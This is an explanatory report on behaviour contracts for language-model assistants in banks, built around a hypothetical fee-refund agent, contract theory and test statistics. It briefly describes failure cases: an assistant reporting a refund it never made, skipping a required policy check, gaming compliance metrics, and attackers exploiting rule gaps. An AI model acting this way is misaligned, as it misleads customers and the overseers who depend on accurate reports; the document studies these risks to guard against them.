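# Behaviour contracts for AI systems in banking

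## Language models in bank workflows and operational risk

A behaviour contract is a written, versioned set of requirements for what a system built on a language model may do and say. Each requirement has a test that shows whether the system met it and a stated consequence if it did not. Banks already answer to supervisors for how their staff behave and how their software works. Some now let language models answer customers, and a few let the models start payments, so a badly chosen sentence can cost a customer or the bank money.

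A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of writing well, then train it further so that its continuations read as useful answers.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. This process repeats on the longer text until the software picks a token that marks the end.

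A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting the operator can choose if the provider allows it. Suppose the text so far ends in "The overdraft fee is $", and only three tokens can come next: 30 with a score of 4, 35 with a score of 2, and 25 with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At 0.5, they are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. If the true fee is $30, the model gives a wrong fee in roughly one answer out of six at the higher temperature and one out of fifty at the lower.

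The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is the main reason the same input can give different outputs. An operator can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the system is still not fully repeatable. Providers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, so the totals can differ in their last digits. This usually has no effect on the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on the changed text. A bank would need to measure how often this happens. A provider may also switch to a newer model without changing the model's name, which can change the output for the same input.

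A model can give the same wrong answer every time, such as quoting a $35 fee when the bank charges a different amount. Nothing in the generation process checks the answer against a ledger or fee schedule. The model scores possible next words using only its training and the text it has just received, so the practical way for a bank to make the correct fee more likely is to include it in that text.

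### From text to action

In a hypothetical case, a retail bank runs an assistant for customers who want a fee refunded. It reads the customer's account, looks up the fee policy, replies, and can refund up to $50. It handles 200,000 conversations a month. One customer writes to ask why the bank took $30 on Tuesday and whether she can have it back.

Her question is only a small part of the prompt, which is all the text the model receives as input. The prompt begins with the bank's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what to leave to staff. The conversation so far comes next. The model keeps no memory of its own between answers, so the application has to supply this history each time. The prompt also describes the other software that the assistant may call.

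Some of the prompt is text that a search program retrieves from the bank's policy library by finding the passages that best match the question. In this case it finds the rule that the bank refunds the first overdraft fee in any twelve months. With that passage in the prompt, a capable model will very probably state the rule correctly. But the search program can return the wrong passage, or the library can hold last year's version of the policy, and the model will then answer just as fluently from the wrong text.

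To do anything beyond writing text, the model has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a refund of $30 to a given account. Ordinary software reads the request, carries it out or refuses it, and adds the result to the model's next prompt. The bank can therefore add a check on the request before any money moves.

Running these parts in a loop produces an agent. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, describe an agent as a system that works out its own approach to a goal, connects to tools, data and other agents, and operates with little or no supervision. The refund assistant is a modest example. No programmer has fixed the order of its steps, so it may read the account first or the policy first, ask the customer a question in between, or go straight to the refund. This lets it handle requests that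 nobody foresaw, but it also means that the bank cannot tell from the program code what the assistant will do.

The bank can read the trace, the ordered record of a session's inputs, outputs and tool calls. For the customer with the $30 fee, a good trace contains her message, a call that reads her account, the transactions that came back, a policy search, the passage it returned, a refund call, the payment system's confirmation and the final reply. A reviewer would learn much less from the reply alone, because the assistant could write "I have refunded your $30 fee" without looking up the policy, or even if no refund went through.

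### What banks use these systems for

The newest official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others replied, 196 in all, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents in detail. Among those 105, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one degree of freedom for their agents:

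| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. In the usual arrangement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the agent recommends an action and a person remains responsible for the decision and its execution.

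A bank's exposure depends a good deal on whether a member of staff reads the output before it has any effect. Drafting aids are safer in this respect, because if an employee corrects a poor draft, the bank loses only that employee's time. Productivity and coding agents were the types that the UK firms had deployed most widely. Goss and colleagues give the example of the American bank PNC, which uses agents to speed up the development of its new mobile app. The Deloitte team warn, however, that in high-volume work staff may come to trust the output too much and approve it unread, which would make a drafting aid close to an autonomous system.

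Fewer firms use agents to deal with customers or move money. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms use agents for automated customer communications, rising to 34% when plans for the coming year are included. The figure is at most 9% for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even with those plans included. The invented refund assistant both talks to customers and pays them, so few firms use anything like it.

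Other counts of customer-facing AI differ widely. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 67% of traditional financial institutions had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond. S&P Global, the ratings and data company, analysed transcripts of earnings calls, investor presentations and conferences from about 550 banks, and found that only 9% reported external-facing AI as of the third quarter of 2025, while 43% reported internal use. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The Cambridge figure covers pilots and every kind of AI support, even simple chatbots, while the S&P Global figures cover only what executives chose to mention. Neither source shows how many of these systems can change a customer's balance. S&P Global adds that most banks still pass complex queries to staff and that,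 largely because of privacy concerns, few institutions have connected the knowledge base behind a customer chatbot to client and transaction data, a connection the refund assistant depends on.

The UK numbers also need some caution. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that they describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector. With 105 full responses, a single firm also shifts a result by about a percentage point. One contrast in the survey is large enough to hold despite these limits. Among full respondents, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic system reviews. Many firms have therefore written down how their AI should behave but have no routine way to check whether it does.

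Many banks also do not own the models they use. Third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of industry respondents ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply.

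A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In a framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

### Operational risk and model risk

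Under the same framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, since it adds to risks that banks already manage. The most important of these for a refund assistant is operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from events outside the bank.

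The Basel definition of operational risk applies to losses from many causes, including a clerk who types the wrong amount, a payment system that sends a transfer twice, a thief who talks his way past a security check, and software that pays a refund nobody approved. It covers legal risk, which includes fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If the assistant misleads a customer and a newspaper reports it, a settlement with the customer counts as operational risk, but the embarrassment alone does not.

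Model risk is the risk of loss from wrong or misused model output. The standard example of wrong output is a credit-scoring model that underestimates how many borrowers will default, so the bank charges too little interest. An example of misuse is applying a sound mortgage model to credit cards. Banks manage this risk mainly by testing a model before they rely on it and comparing its estimates with what later happens.

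A language model fits awkwardly into that practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), US guidance from April 2026, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A paragraph that explains an overdraft fee is hardly an estimate. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and fast-changing, but wrong output from these systems is just as costly to a bank when the guidance doesn't cover them.

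The refund assistant can create operational risk with or without model risk. Suppose the policy library still holds last year's fee schedule and the model reports it accurately. The model has worked as intended, but the process for updating documents has failed, which is operational risk. Now suppose the correct schedule is in the prompt and the model writes $35 where the schedule has $30. The wrong output is model risk, and a resulting loss also fits the Basel definition of operational risk because a system failed. A bank that validates only the model will miss the first case. It has to examine the whole system, including the document library, the tools and the hand-over to staff.

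### Three ways the refund assistant can fail

The assistant can quote a wrong fee because of random variation in how it generates text or because it relies on an outdated document. Random errors are scattered. If the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and makes such an error in an assumed one in a thousand, 200 customers a month get a wrong figure, and few of them are likely to compare answers. If the error comes from an outdated document and one conversation in ten concerns that fee, the same wrong figure can reach 20,000 customers in a month, or more than 600 a day until someone notices. Human staff can also repeat a shared mistake, such as when head office sends out a wrong circular, but some of them may remember the old figure and question the new one. With an assistant, the bank has to build that check itself. The direct loss per customer may be small, but a bank that has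 misquoted a charge to thousands of people may have to trace them all and correct the error.

A second failure is a refund without a policy check. The customer describes her hardship, the model immediately produces a refund call, and the payment software, which checks only that the amount is no more than $50, pays. Because of this limit, 200 such refunds in a month, at one per conversation, cost the bank at most $10,000. The failure is harder to judge because many of the customers would have qualified anyway. In those cases the bank has lost nothing, but the assistant has skipped a step that the bank requires, and if it keeps doing so, it may pay people who do not qualify next month. A reviewer needs the traces to see that the policy search is missing, because the amounts in the harmless cases look correct. Whether the bank should treat such a case as an incident depends on what its written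 contract for the assistant requires.

The assistant can also fail to pass on a complaint. Suppose a customer writes that this is the third wrong charge since spring and that she wants somebody to look into it. The assistant apologises and refunds the latest fee. Its replies are polite and accurate, the refund is within policy, and she may give the conversation a good rating, but the complaint never reaches the complaints team. If the law gives the bank a deadline for replying, the deadline may pass before any employee knows that she complained, and a penalty for that would count as legal risk under the Basel definition. The error is a tool call that the assistant did not make. To find it, a reviewer has to recognise from her words that she was complaining, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

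## What a behaviour contract is and what it is not

When the refund assistant pays an eligible customer without searching the policy, it has failed only if the bank required the search. Programmers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because a program's output is right or wrong only relative to a statement of what the program should do. They developed a method for writing such statements that also determines who has to fix a failure, and behaviour contracts take most of their structure from it.

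### From preconditions to assumptions and guarantees

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote the link between a program and its purpose like this:

P {Q} R

If P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is what later writers call the postcondition. For a conventional refund routine, P could be that an account has a balance of B and an unrefunded fee of F. R could be that the balance is B + F and the ledger marks the fee as refunded. The formula covers only runs that finish, so a routine that never finishes doesn't break it. A requirement that something happen, such as passing a complaint to staff, therefore needs a deadline too.

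Hoare meant these statements to be used in proofs. He held that anyone can in principle deduce from a program's text everything it will do. Then as now, programmers usually tried a fair variety of cases and came to believe that the program would always work.

Design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer built into his programming language Eiffel, uses the same two conditions to divide responsibility. Meyer (1992) explains it in *Applying "Design by Contract"* with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy, too big or not paid for. In software, the code that calls a routine is the client and the routine is the courier. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is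 a bug in the routine. Meyer adds the invariant, a condition that must hold when an object is created and after every operation that other code can call, though it may be false while an operation is running. A bank's ledger might have the invariant that refunds on an account never exceed the fees charged to it.

Two of Meyer's rules apply directly to the refund assistant. Under the first, No Hidden Clauses, a client who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add more conditions. If the bank's policy is to refund the first overdraft fee in any twelve months, an assistant that also requires proof of hardship breaks this rule. Under the second, a new version of a routine may require less of its callers or deliver more to them, but it may not require more or deliver less. If the bank's present model serves customers in English and Spanish, a newer one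 that writes better English but poor Spanish is not an acceptable replacement, however high its average score.

Preconditions and postconditions suit a single program that runs from start to finish. Engineers developed assume-guarantee contracts for systems such as cars and aircraft, which contain many parts from different suppliers, all running at once. The assumption describes what a part's surroundings must supply, and the guarantee describes what the part must then do. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) identifies incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause of rework between manufacturers and suppliers. Writing the assumptions down exposes these gaps early and makes someone responsible for each one.

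The refund assistant has hidden assumptions of this kind. A customer might open one chat on her phone and another on her laptop. Both sessions look up the $30 fee, find it unrefunded, and refund it. Meyer describes the same problem in programs that run in parallel, where one program checks that a queue has room and another fills it before the first can act. The hidden assumption here is that no other session is refunding the fee, and some part of the bank's software has to make that true.

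Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply assume-guarantee contracts to agents built on language models. Their condition for a system M to satisfy a contract is

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the system delivers its guarantee. In words, whatever the system does, either it delivers the guarantee or its surroundings have broken the assumption. In their own example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit.

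Separating a contract's assumptions from its guarantees makes different people responsible for different causes of a wrong fee. Suppose the contract assumes that the bank's policy department delivers each new fee schedule by the day it takes effect, and guarantees that the assistant quotes the latest schedule delivered. If a fee is wrong because the schedule is outdated, the assumption has failed and the department has to act, whereas the assistant's owner has to act if the model misquotes the schedule, because that breaks the guarantee. ContrAgent, the software that Xiao and colleagues built, blocks an action in both cases but records whether the assumption or the guarantee failed.

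The formula also has a loophole, because every system satisfies a contract whose assumption is never true. If a team wrote "assuming the model follows its instructions", each answer that broke the instructions would count as a failed assumption instead of a violation. "Assuming the customer uses the complaints form" would excuse every complaint that the assistant missed in ordinary conversation. An assumption should therefore describe only things outside the system that the contract binds, and somebody has to be responsible for each of those things.

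### Binding a system that contains a language model

Hoare's deduction from the program text does not work for a language model, because nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers what it will write. A bank can test and monitor the model but has no proof that the next answer will be correct. For this reason, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines contracts that hold with a stated probability.

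The model also cannot be a party to the contract. A courier has a reason to hurry because he can lose money and customers if he delivers late, but a language model has no money to lose. A warning about penalties in its prompt is just more input text, which may or may not change the output. Meyer's routines could not be parties either; the party was the programmer, who could open the routine and repair it. A bank that rents its model from a provider usually cannot repair the model, but it can change the prompt, the document library, the tools, the payment limits and the hand-over to staff, or choose another model. The contract therefore binds the whole deployed system, through a person at the bank who has the authority to make these changes.

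Some of Meyer's advice therefore needs adjusting. He opposed defensive programming, the habit of checking the same condition in several places, because every extra check adds code that can itself go wrong. In his method, either the caller or the routine is responsible for each condition, never both. On a strict reading, a bank that states the $50 refund limit in the prompt should not check it again in the payment software. But Meyer's rule works only if the responsible side is reliable. The bank can keep to the rule by making the payment software alone responsible for the limit. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the line in the prompt, but the line is still worth having because it makes refused refund calls less common.

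He also treated checks on a running program mainly as a debugging aid, and thought developers might not need to keep checking the postconditions of a library they had good reason to trust. A bank has weaker grounds for trusting a language model. A month without violations is evidence about the customers and the model during that month, and both can change.

### Five marks of a contract

A clause belongs in a behaviour contract if it is observable, decidable, owned and versioned, and has a consequence. The table applies these five criteria to one clause for the refund assistant: "Before any refund call, the assistant has retrieved the refund rule now in force."

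| Mark | How the clause meets it |
|---|---|
| Observable | The trace records each policy search, the passage it returned and each refund call, in order |
| Decidable | A program looks for the current rule among the passages retrieved before the call and answers yes or no |
| Owned | The head of customer operations answers for it and can change the assistant or switch it off |
| Versioned | The clause is part of version 7 of the contract, and every trace carries the version number |
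| Consequence | The payment software refuses the call, and the conversation goes to a member of staff |

Requirements in a behaviour contract must be observable, so they cannot cover what the model understands or intends, which no record shows. Xiao and colleagues' contracts use only facts that software can read from a session, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether the amount is below a limit, or how many calls the agent has made.

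"Decidable" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics. It requires a stated procedure that gives a yes or no for any complete record, and qualified people who apply the procedure must mostly agree. The answer may not be available immediately. For example, if a clause requires the assistant to pass on every complaint before the session ends, then after a customer complains, the clause is neither kept nor broken until the assistant passes the complaint on or the session ends. ContrAgent, which expresses its requirements in a logic of events over time, also keeps such an obligation open until the end of the session.

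A behaviour contract should have an owner and a version because somebody may later question a decision made under it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes that an agent's owner sign its rules, and that the rules sit outside the model in numbered versions that nobody can alter afterwards. Each action would then produce a signed receipt identifying the version in force, so that an auditor could repeat the decision. If a bank lowers its refund limit from $50 to $40 in June, a reviewer who finds a $45 refund from May needs to know which limit applied. The receipts prove only which rules the software consulted, not that the rules were good.

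A consequence can be a refused payment, a corrected letter to the customer, a review by staff or the withdrawal of the assistant from service, and need not be a punishment. The bank should choose it before a violation happens, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain the violation away.

### What is not a behaviour contract

Banks already have access permissions that determine which systems an agent may use and how much it may pay. Kaul and colleagues show why these are not enough. An agent may have permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount, while its owner also requires a manager's approval or the customer's consent. A refund made without the required approval or consent would pass the permission check but violate the owner's requirement.

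The system prompt is the document most similar to a contract, and the two often contain the same sentences. But a contract sets requirements for the people who run the system, whereas a prompt instructs the model. Even a numbered and dated prompt includes no test of whether the model followed it. Bhardwaj similarly argues that prompts have no precise meaning and no enforcement mechanism. Bhardwaj also makes the much larger claim that the lack of formal contracts is the root cause of frequent failures in agent projects, but benchmark sessions cannot establish why whole projects fail.

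Some model providers publish a document that describes how their models should behave with everyone who uses them. A bank can learn from it how a model is meant to treat conflicting instructions, for example, but it contains nothing about the bank's own overdraft fee. The provider also owns the document and can revise it without asking the bank. Training a model on written principles has the same limit. Bhardwaj notes that it can reduce violations but cannot enforce a rule specific to one deployment.

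Unlike a behaviour contract, a provider's usage policy limits what the bank may do with the model, not how the model behaves. The usual penalty for a breach is loss of access. The bank could comply with the policy even if its assistant repeatedly misquoted fees.

Supplier agreements come closer to behaviour contracts, since they have owners, versions and serious consequences, and supervisors take an interest in them. However, they cover the service that one company sells to another, including its price, availability and handling of data. The provider did not write the bank's prompt or choose its tools, and is unlikely to accept liability for a refund made without a policy search. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) presents technical contracts as a complement to legal ones, and a bank can use them together. For example, if the behaviour contract assumes that the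 provider gives 90 days' notice before it withdraws a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model), the bank can secure that notice in the supplier agreement.

An output filter is software that blocks or rewrites answers that match a forbidden pattern. It can enforce a clause, but it is not itself the requirement. A bank that has only the filter may find after a year that nobody remembers why a phrase is on the list. Filters that look at one answer at a time also cannot check anything that depends on earlier events, such as whether a refund the assistant reports went through.

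A test suite is a set of prepared conversations with expected results, which a team runs before releasing a new version. It provides evidence that the system keeps a clause in the cases somebody thought of. The contract also applies to every live conversation, including those unlike any of the tests. Hoare hoped to replace this kind of testing with proof. A bank using a language model still has to rely on testing cases, so it also needs checks that continue after release.

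### Two hard cases

Suppose the assistant's prompt contains the line "never promise a refund". The word "promise" is too ambiguous for a usable clause, even though the bank could easily add an owner, a version number and a consequence, and the rule is observable because the trace records the words of every reply. "You should see the $30 back by Friday" sounds like a promise. "Customers in your position usually qualify" may or may not be one, and reviewers would probably disagree. "I have refunded your fee", said after the payment system has confirmed the refund, reports a completed action, and the assistant should be able to say it. A usable version would read "No reply states that the bank has paid or will pay a refund unless the payment system has already confirmed it in the same session." This settles the first and third replies, but the second remains a matter of judgement, so the bank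 has to settle it with written examples or accept some disagreement.

A rule that answers must be "fair" has more serious problems. It is not decidable, because two careful reviewers can read the same conversation, mean different things by "fair" and both be right. Fairness could mean that two customers with the same history get the same decision, which a reviewer can't check from a single trace. It could also mean that the assistant doesn't press a confused customer into accepting a smaller refund, or that the refund policy itself is reasonable, which the assistant doesn't decide. The bank can extract narrower clauses from the rule, such as one requiring that changing only the customer's name in a test conversation doesn't change the refund decision. But an assistant can satisfy that clause and still treat every customer badly. "Be fair" is still useful as a statement of purpose, against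 which the bank judges whether its narrower clauses are the right ones.

### The argument in five premises

The case for behaviour contracts in a bank rests on five premises:

1. The bank can write down in advance the behaviours that matter.
2. It can observe violations with a tolerable rate of error.
3. It can stop violations before they take effect, without relying on the model's obedience.
4. It can restore an earlier, safer version of the system.
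5. Fewer violations then lead to smaller losses.

If all five are true, a bank has good reason to expect a contract to save it money and spare its customers trouble. The other four depend heavily on the first, because nobody can count violations of a requirement that hasn't been written, or say which of two versions is safer without some account of what safety requires.

Economists have a standard objection to the first premise, which is that practically every contract is incomplete. It fails to settle what the parties should do in some situation that could arise. People do not foresee everything, and describing every case they do foresee would take more effort than it is worth. Human contracts work anyway because courts fill the gaps with terms implied by law, and custom guides what both sides expect of each other. Even Meyer's courier contract depends on this, since he treats the relevant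 laws and common business practices as part of every such contract, though nobody repeats them in the text.

Suppose a fault in the bank's payment system delays a customer's wages by a day, and her account incurs three overdraft fees of $30. She asks the refund assistant for the money back. The assistant retrieves the rule now in force, refunds the first fee, and explains politely and correctly that the rule covers only one fee in twelve months. It has followed every clause, but the customer is still $60 short because of the bank's mistake. An experienced clerk would probably have seen that the rule was not meant for this case and asked a manager. The bank had no written rule against charging customers for its own faults because nobody thought staff needed one.

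A capable model might well detect the problem too, since it has been trained on a great deal of text by people who share these customs. That would help the customer, but it would do little to support the first premise, because the bank would be relying on the model's judgement in a situation that no clause or test covers.

The five marks make gaps in a behaviour contract harder to fill. Human contracts fill many of their gaps with deliberately broad standards, such as good faith or reasonable care, which a court applies later. "Be fair" is such a standard, and a behaviour contract cannot use it because its terms must be decidable. A behaviour contract is therefore likely to be more incomplete than the employment contract of the clerk whose work the assistant does.

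People may also look for gaps in the contract. Kaul and colleagues define a successful attack on an agent as one that makes it do something its permissions allow but its owner did not intend, and they list incomplete rules among the weaknesses an attacker can exploit. If customers discover that a particular story always gets a refund, and no clause covers it, the bank should expect many of them to use it.

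Defenders of contracts can reply that a partial contract still covers the failures a bank knows about. Wrong fees, refunds without a policy search and missed complaints are foreseeable, and a bank that prevents them is better off even if something else goes wrong. Each new failure can also become a clause in the next version. This reply seems right to me, though limited, and having no written requirements leaves the same gaps and more.

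However, this reply leaves only a weaker form of the first premise, that a bank can write down many of the behaviours that matter, mostly those that have already gone wrong somewhere. Such a contract protects least against new errors, which may be more expensive than the frequent, familiar ones it handles best. Perfect compliance also no longer shows that the assistant treats customers properly, only that it does what the clauses require. If the team adjusts the assistant until its compliance figures look good, the team may end up with a model that runs a policy search before every refund and ignores the result.

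A bank can limit the damage from unforeseen cases by deciding in advance what happens when no clause applies. This is fairly easy for tool calls. The bank lists the operations the assistant may carry out, the software refuses everything else, and the $50 limit caps each refund whatever the reason. It is much harder for conversation, because an assistant restricted to a list of permitted sentences could not hold a conversation with customers. A clause that sends unusual cases to staff helps only if something identifies them as unusual. The customer with the three fees asked an ordinary question about an overdraft, and the bank would count her conversation as handled correctly in its monthly figures.

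## Turning bank policy into measurable requirements

Banks write their policies for staff, who can ask a manager what a sentence means or watch what colleagues do. A program that checks a trace can't do this, so the bank has to settle the meaning beforehand. Suppose the invented bank's service policy includes the sentence "Staff must pass complaints to the complaints team promptly." A new clerk could work with that, but to turn it into a requirement for the refund assistant, the bank must define what counts as a complaint, what counts as passing one on, and how long "promptly" is.

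### From a policy sentence to a clause

The drafter starts with the scope. The sentence covers staff, so the bank extends it to every conversation between the assistant and a customer. This includes conversations that end in a refund, because a customer who gets her $30 back may still want somebody to find out why the charge keeps recurring. The bank defines a complaint as any statement that the customer is dissatisfied with something the bank did or failed to do, whether or not she uses the word "complaint". So "this is the third wrong charge since spring" is a complaint and "can I have my fee back?" is not. "I can't believe you charge $30 for this" is borderline, but the bank decides to count it because an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes, while a missed complaint can make the bank miss a legal deadline. The drafter includes all three sentences in the contract as worked examples.

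The clause also needs an observable event. A trace can show a tool call that opens a case in the complaints system and the confirmation that came back, but it cannot show that somebody has "passed on" a complaint. The drafter should make the confirmation the required event, since a call can fail. "Promptly" becomes "before the session ends", and the bank has to define when a session ends, for example after ten minutes without a message.

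Next, the drafter chooses how to check whether the assistant kept the clause. The cheapest option is a rule, meaning a program that reads the trace and gives the same answer every time. But a rule that searches for the word "complaint" would miss the customer with the third wrong charge. Another option is a system of record, a database that the bank treats as authoritative, such as its ledger. Here, the complaints register can show whether a case arrived, but not whether one should have. To decide that, the bank needs a person or a judge model, whose mistakes it has to measure separately. The bank uses a judge model on every conversation and has staff read the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

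Many service rules depend on the conversation in this way. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) extracted 43 requirements by hand from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. The details of the tool call are enough to check 14 of them, such as a limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the dialogue or an earlier lookup. By the researchers' labels, 10 of these need only the result of a lookup, which a program with access to the whole trace can read. Checking the remaining 19, or 44% of all the requirements, involves interpreting what people said, such as whether a customer agreed after seeing a full summary of the booking.

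The bank next sets the threshold for a breach. This is a hard clause because a single missed complaint breaches it. A soft clause would tolerate the miss if the assistant corrected it within a set number of steps. But the assistant will miss some complaints in any large month, so the bank also sets a miss rate above which it must act on the assistant as a whole. If one conversation in fifty contains a complaint, there are 4,000 complaints a month, and a limit of one in 200 allows 20 misses. The bank needs to know how often its clerks miss complaints to judge whether that limit is strict or lax.

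Finally, the clause needs an owner and a procedure for missed complaints. The bank chooses the head of customer operations, who, unlike the head of complaints, can change the assistant. For each missed complaint, staff open a case by hand and date it from the customer's message. If misses exceed the monthly limit, the software sends staff every conversation with a sign of dissatisfaction until somebody fixes the problem.

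### The refund assistant's contract

Applying the same steps to the rest of the bank's policy produces ten clauses. The head of payments owns clauses 3 and 4, and the head of customer operations owns the others.

| | Clause | Type | What decides | If the assistant breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every fee in a reply matches the latest fee schedule delivered | Hard | A rule compares each amount with the schedule | Staff send the customer a correction |
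| 2 | Before any refund call, the assistant has retrieved the refund rule now in force | Hard | A rule reads the order of events in the trace | Payment software refuses the call; staff take over |
| 3 | Every refund is for a fee that is eligible under that rule | Hard | The ledger | Payment software refuses the call |
| 4 | Refunds in one conversation total no more than $50 | Hard | A rule adds up the refund calls | Payment software refuses the call |
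| 5 | No reply states that the bank has paid or will pay a refund unless the payment system has already confirmed it in the same session | Hard | A judge model finds the statement; the payment record settles it | Staff contact the customer |
| 6 | No reply contains account data before the customer passes the identity check, or another customer's data at any time | Hard | A rule compares the reply with the identity log and account records | Software withholds the reply; the privacy team investigates |
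| 7 | If a customer complains, the complaints system confirms a case before the session ends | Hard | A judge model, the complaints register, and a person for doubtful cases | Staff open the case by hand |
| 8 | No reply recommends a loan, an investment or another financial product | Hard | A judge model; a person reviews each case it finds | Staff contact the customer and withdraw the advice |
| 9 | No reply blames, mocks or pressures the customer | Soft: the next reply puts it right | A judge model, with a person reading a sample | The conversation goes to staff |
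| 10 | If a customer asks for a person, the assistant hands her over | Soft: within two replies | A judge model finds the request; the trace shows the transfer | Software makes the transfer |

A clause is hard if a later correction can't repair most of the harm from breaking it, and soft if it can. An apology can undo most of the harm of a brusque sentence, but not the harm of revealing an account number to a stranger. Clause 1 is hard because the customer may close the chat before the assistant corrects a wrong fee. Clause 4 limits the total because a $50 limit on each call would allow $500 over ten calls.

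Five of the ten clauses depend at least partly on a judge model, a proportion close to the airline's 19 in 43. Those five include the complaint and advice clauses, where mistakes could be expensive.

A drafter can find missing clauses by checking the contract against published lists of risks. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, includes a customer-service system that gives investment advice when its licence covers only general account information, which clause 8 addresses. It also lists an overly definite tone on complex regulatory matters, which clause 9 does not cover, so the bank may want an eleventh clause. The catalogue describes these risks in general terms, so the bank still has to find an event and a test for each.

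### What a clean test run shows

Before release, the bank wants evidence that the assistant will break a clause in fewer than 0.1% of conversations (200 a month). The usual evidence is a run of test conversations without a violation.

Suppose each test independently breaks a clause with probability p. The chance that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

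(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the bank needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 trials, which rounds up to 2,995.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, about one team in twenty would still get 2,995 trials without a violation by chance. A single violation raises the number of trials required to about 4,740. For clause 6, shown in the last row, the bank would need as many clean tests as it has conversations in three months to show that the assistant will leak data less than once a month. Software that withholds a reply that leaks data is much more useful for this clause than further testing.

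A conversation tests a clause only if the clause applies to it. In 2,995 ordinary conversations, about 60 customers complain. Even if the assistant passes on all 60 complaints, the upper bound on the share it misses is about 5%, which is ten times the bank's limit of one in 200. At that rate, the assistant would miss 200 of the 4,000 complaints a month. To support its limit, the bank needs about 600 tests that contain a complaint, all without a miss.

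More clauses also give a system more chances to pass one by luck. If a contract has ten clauses and the bank accepts a 5% risk of false reassurance on each, the risk for at least one of them can be as high as 50%. Cutting the risk to 0.5% per clause keeps the total at 5% or less, but each clause then needs about 5,300 trials without a violation to show a violation rate below 0.1%.

### When the tests resemble each other or miss real customers

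All these figures assume that the trials are independent. A cheap way to get 3,000 tests is to write 300 situations and have a language model reword each of them until there are ten versions. If the assistant handles all ten versions of a situation alike, the bank has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for cases in between:

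effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per situation, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 tests give as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the bound corresponds to 1,100 violations a month. The team cannot estimate the correlation from a run without violations, because every result is the same. It has to assume a value, or count each situation, rather than each prompt, as one test.

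Repeating the same prompt helps to find faults that appear only on some runs, which FINOS warn can escape diagnosis. But 3,000 runs of one question show only how often the assistant fails on that question.

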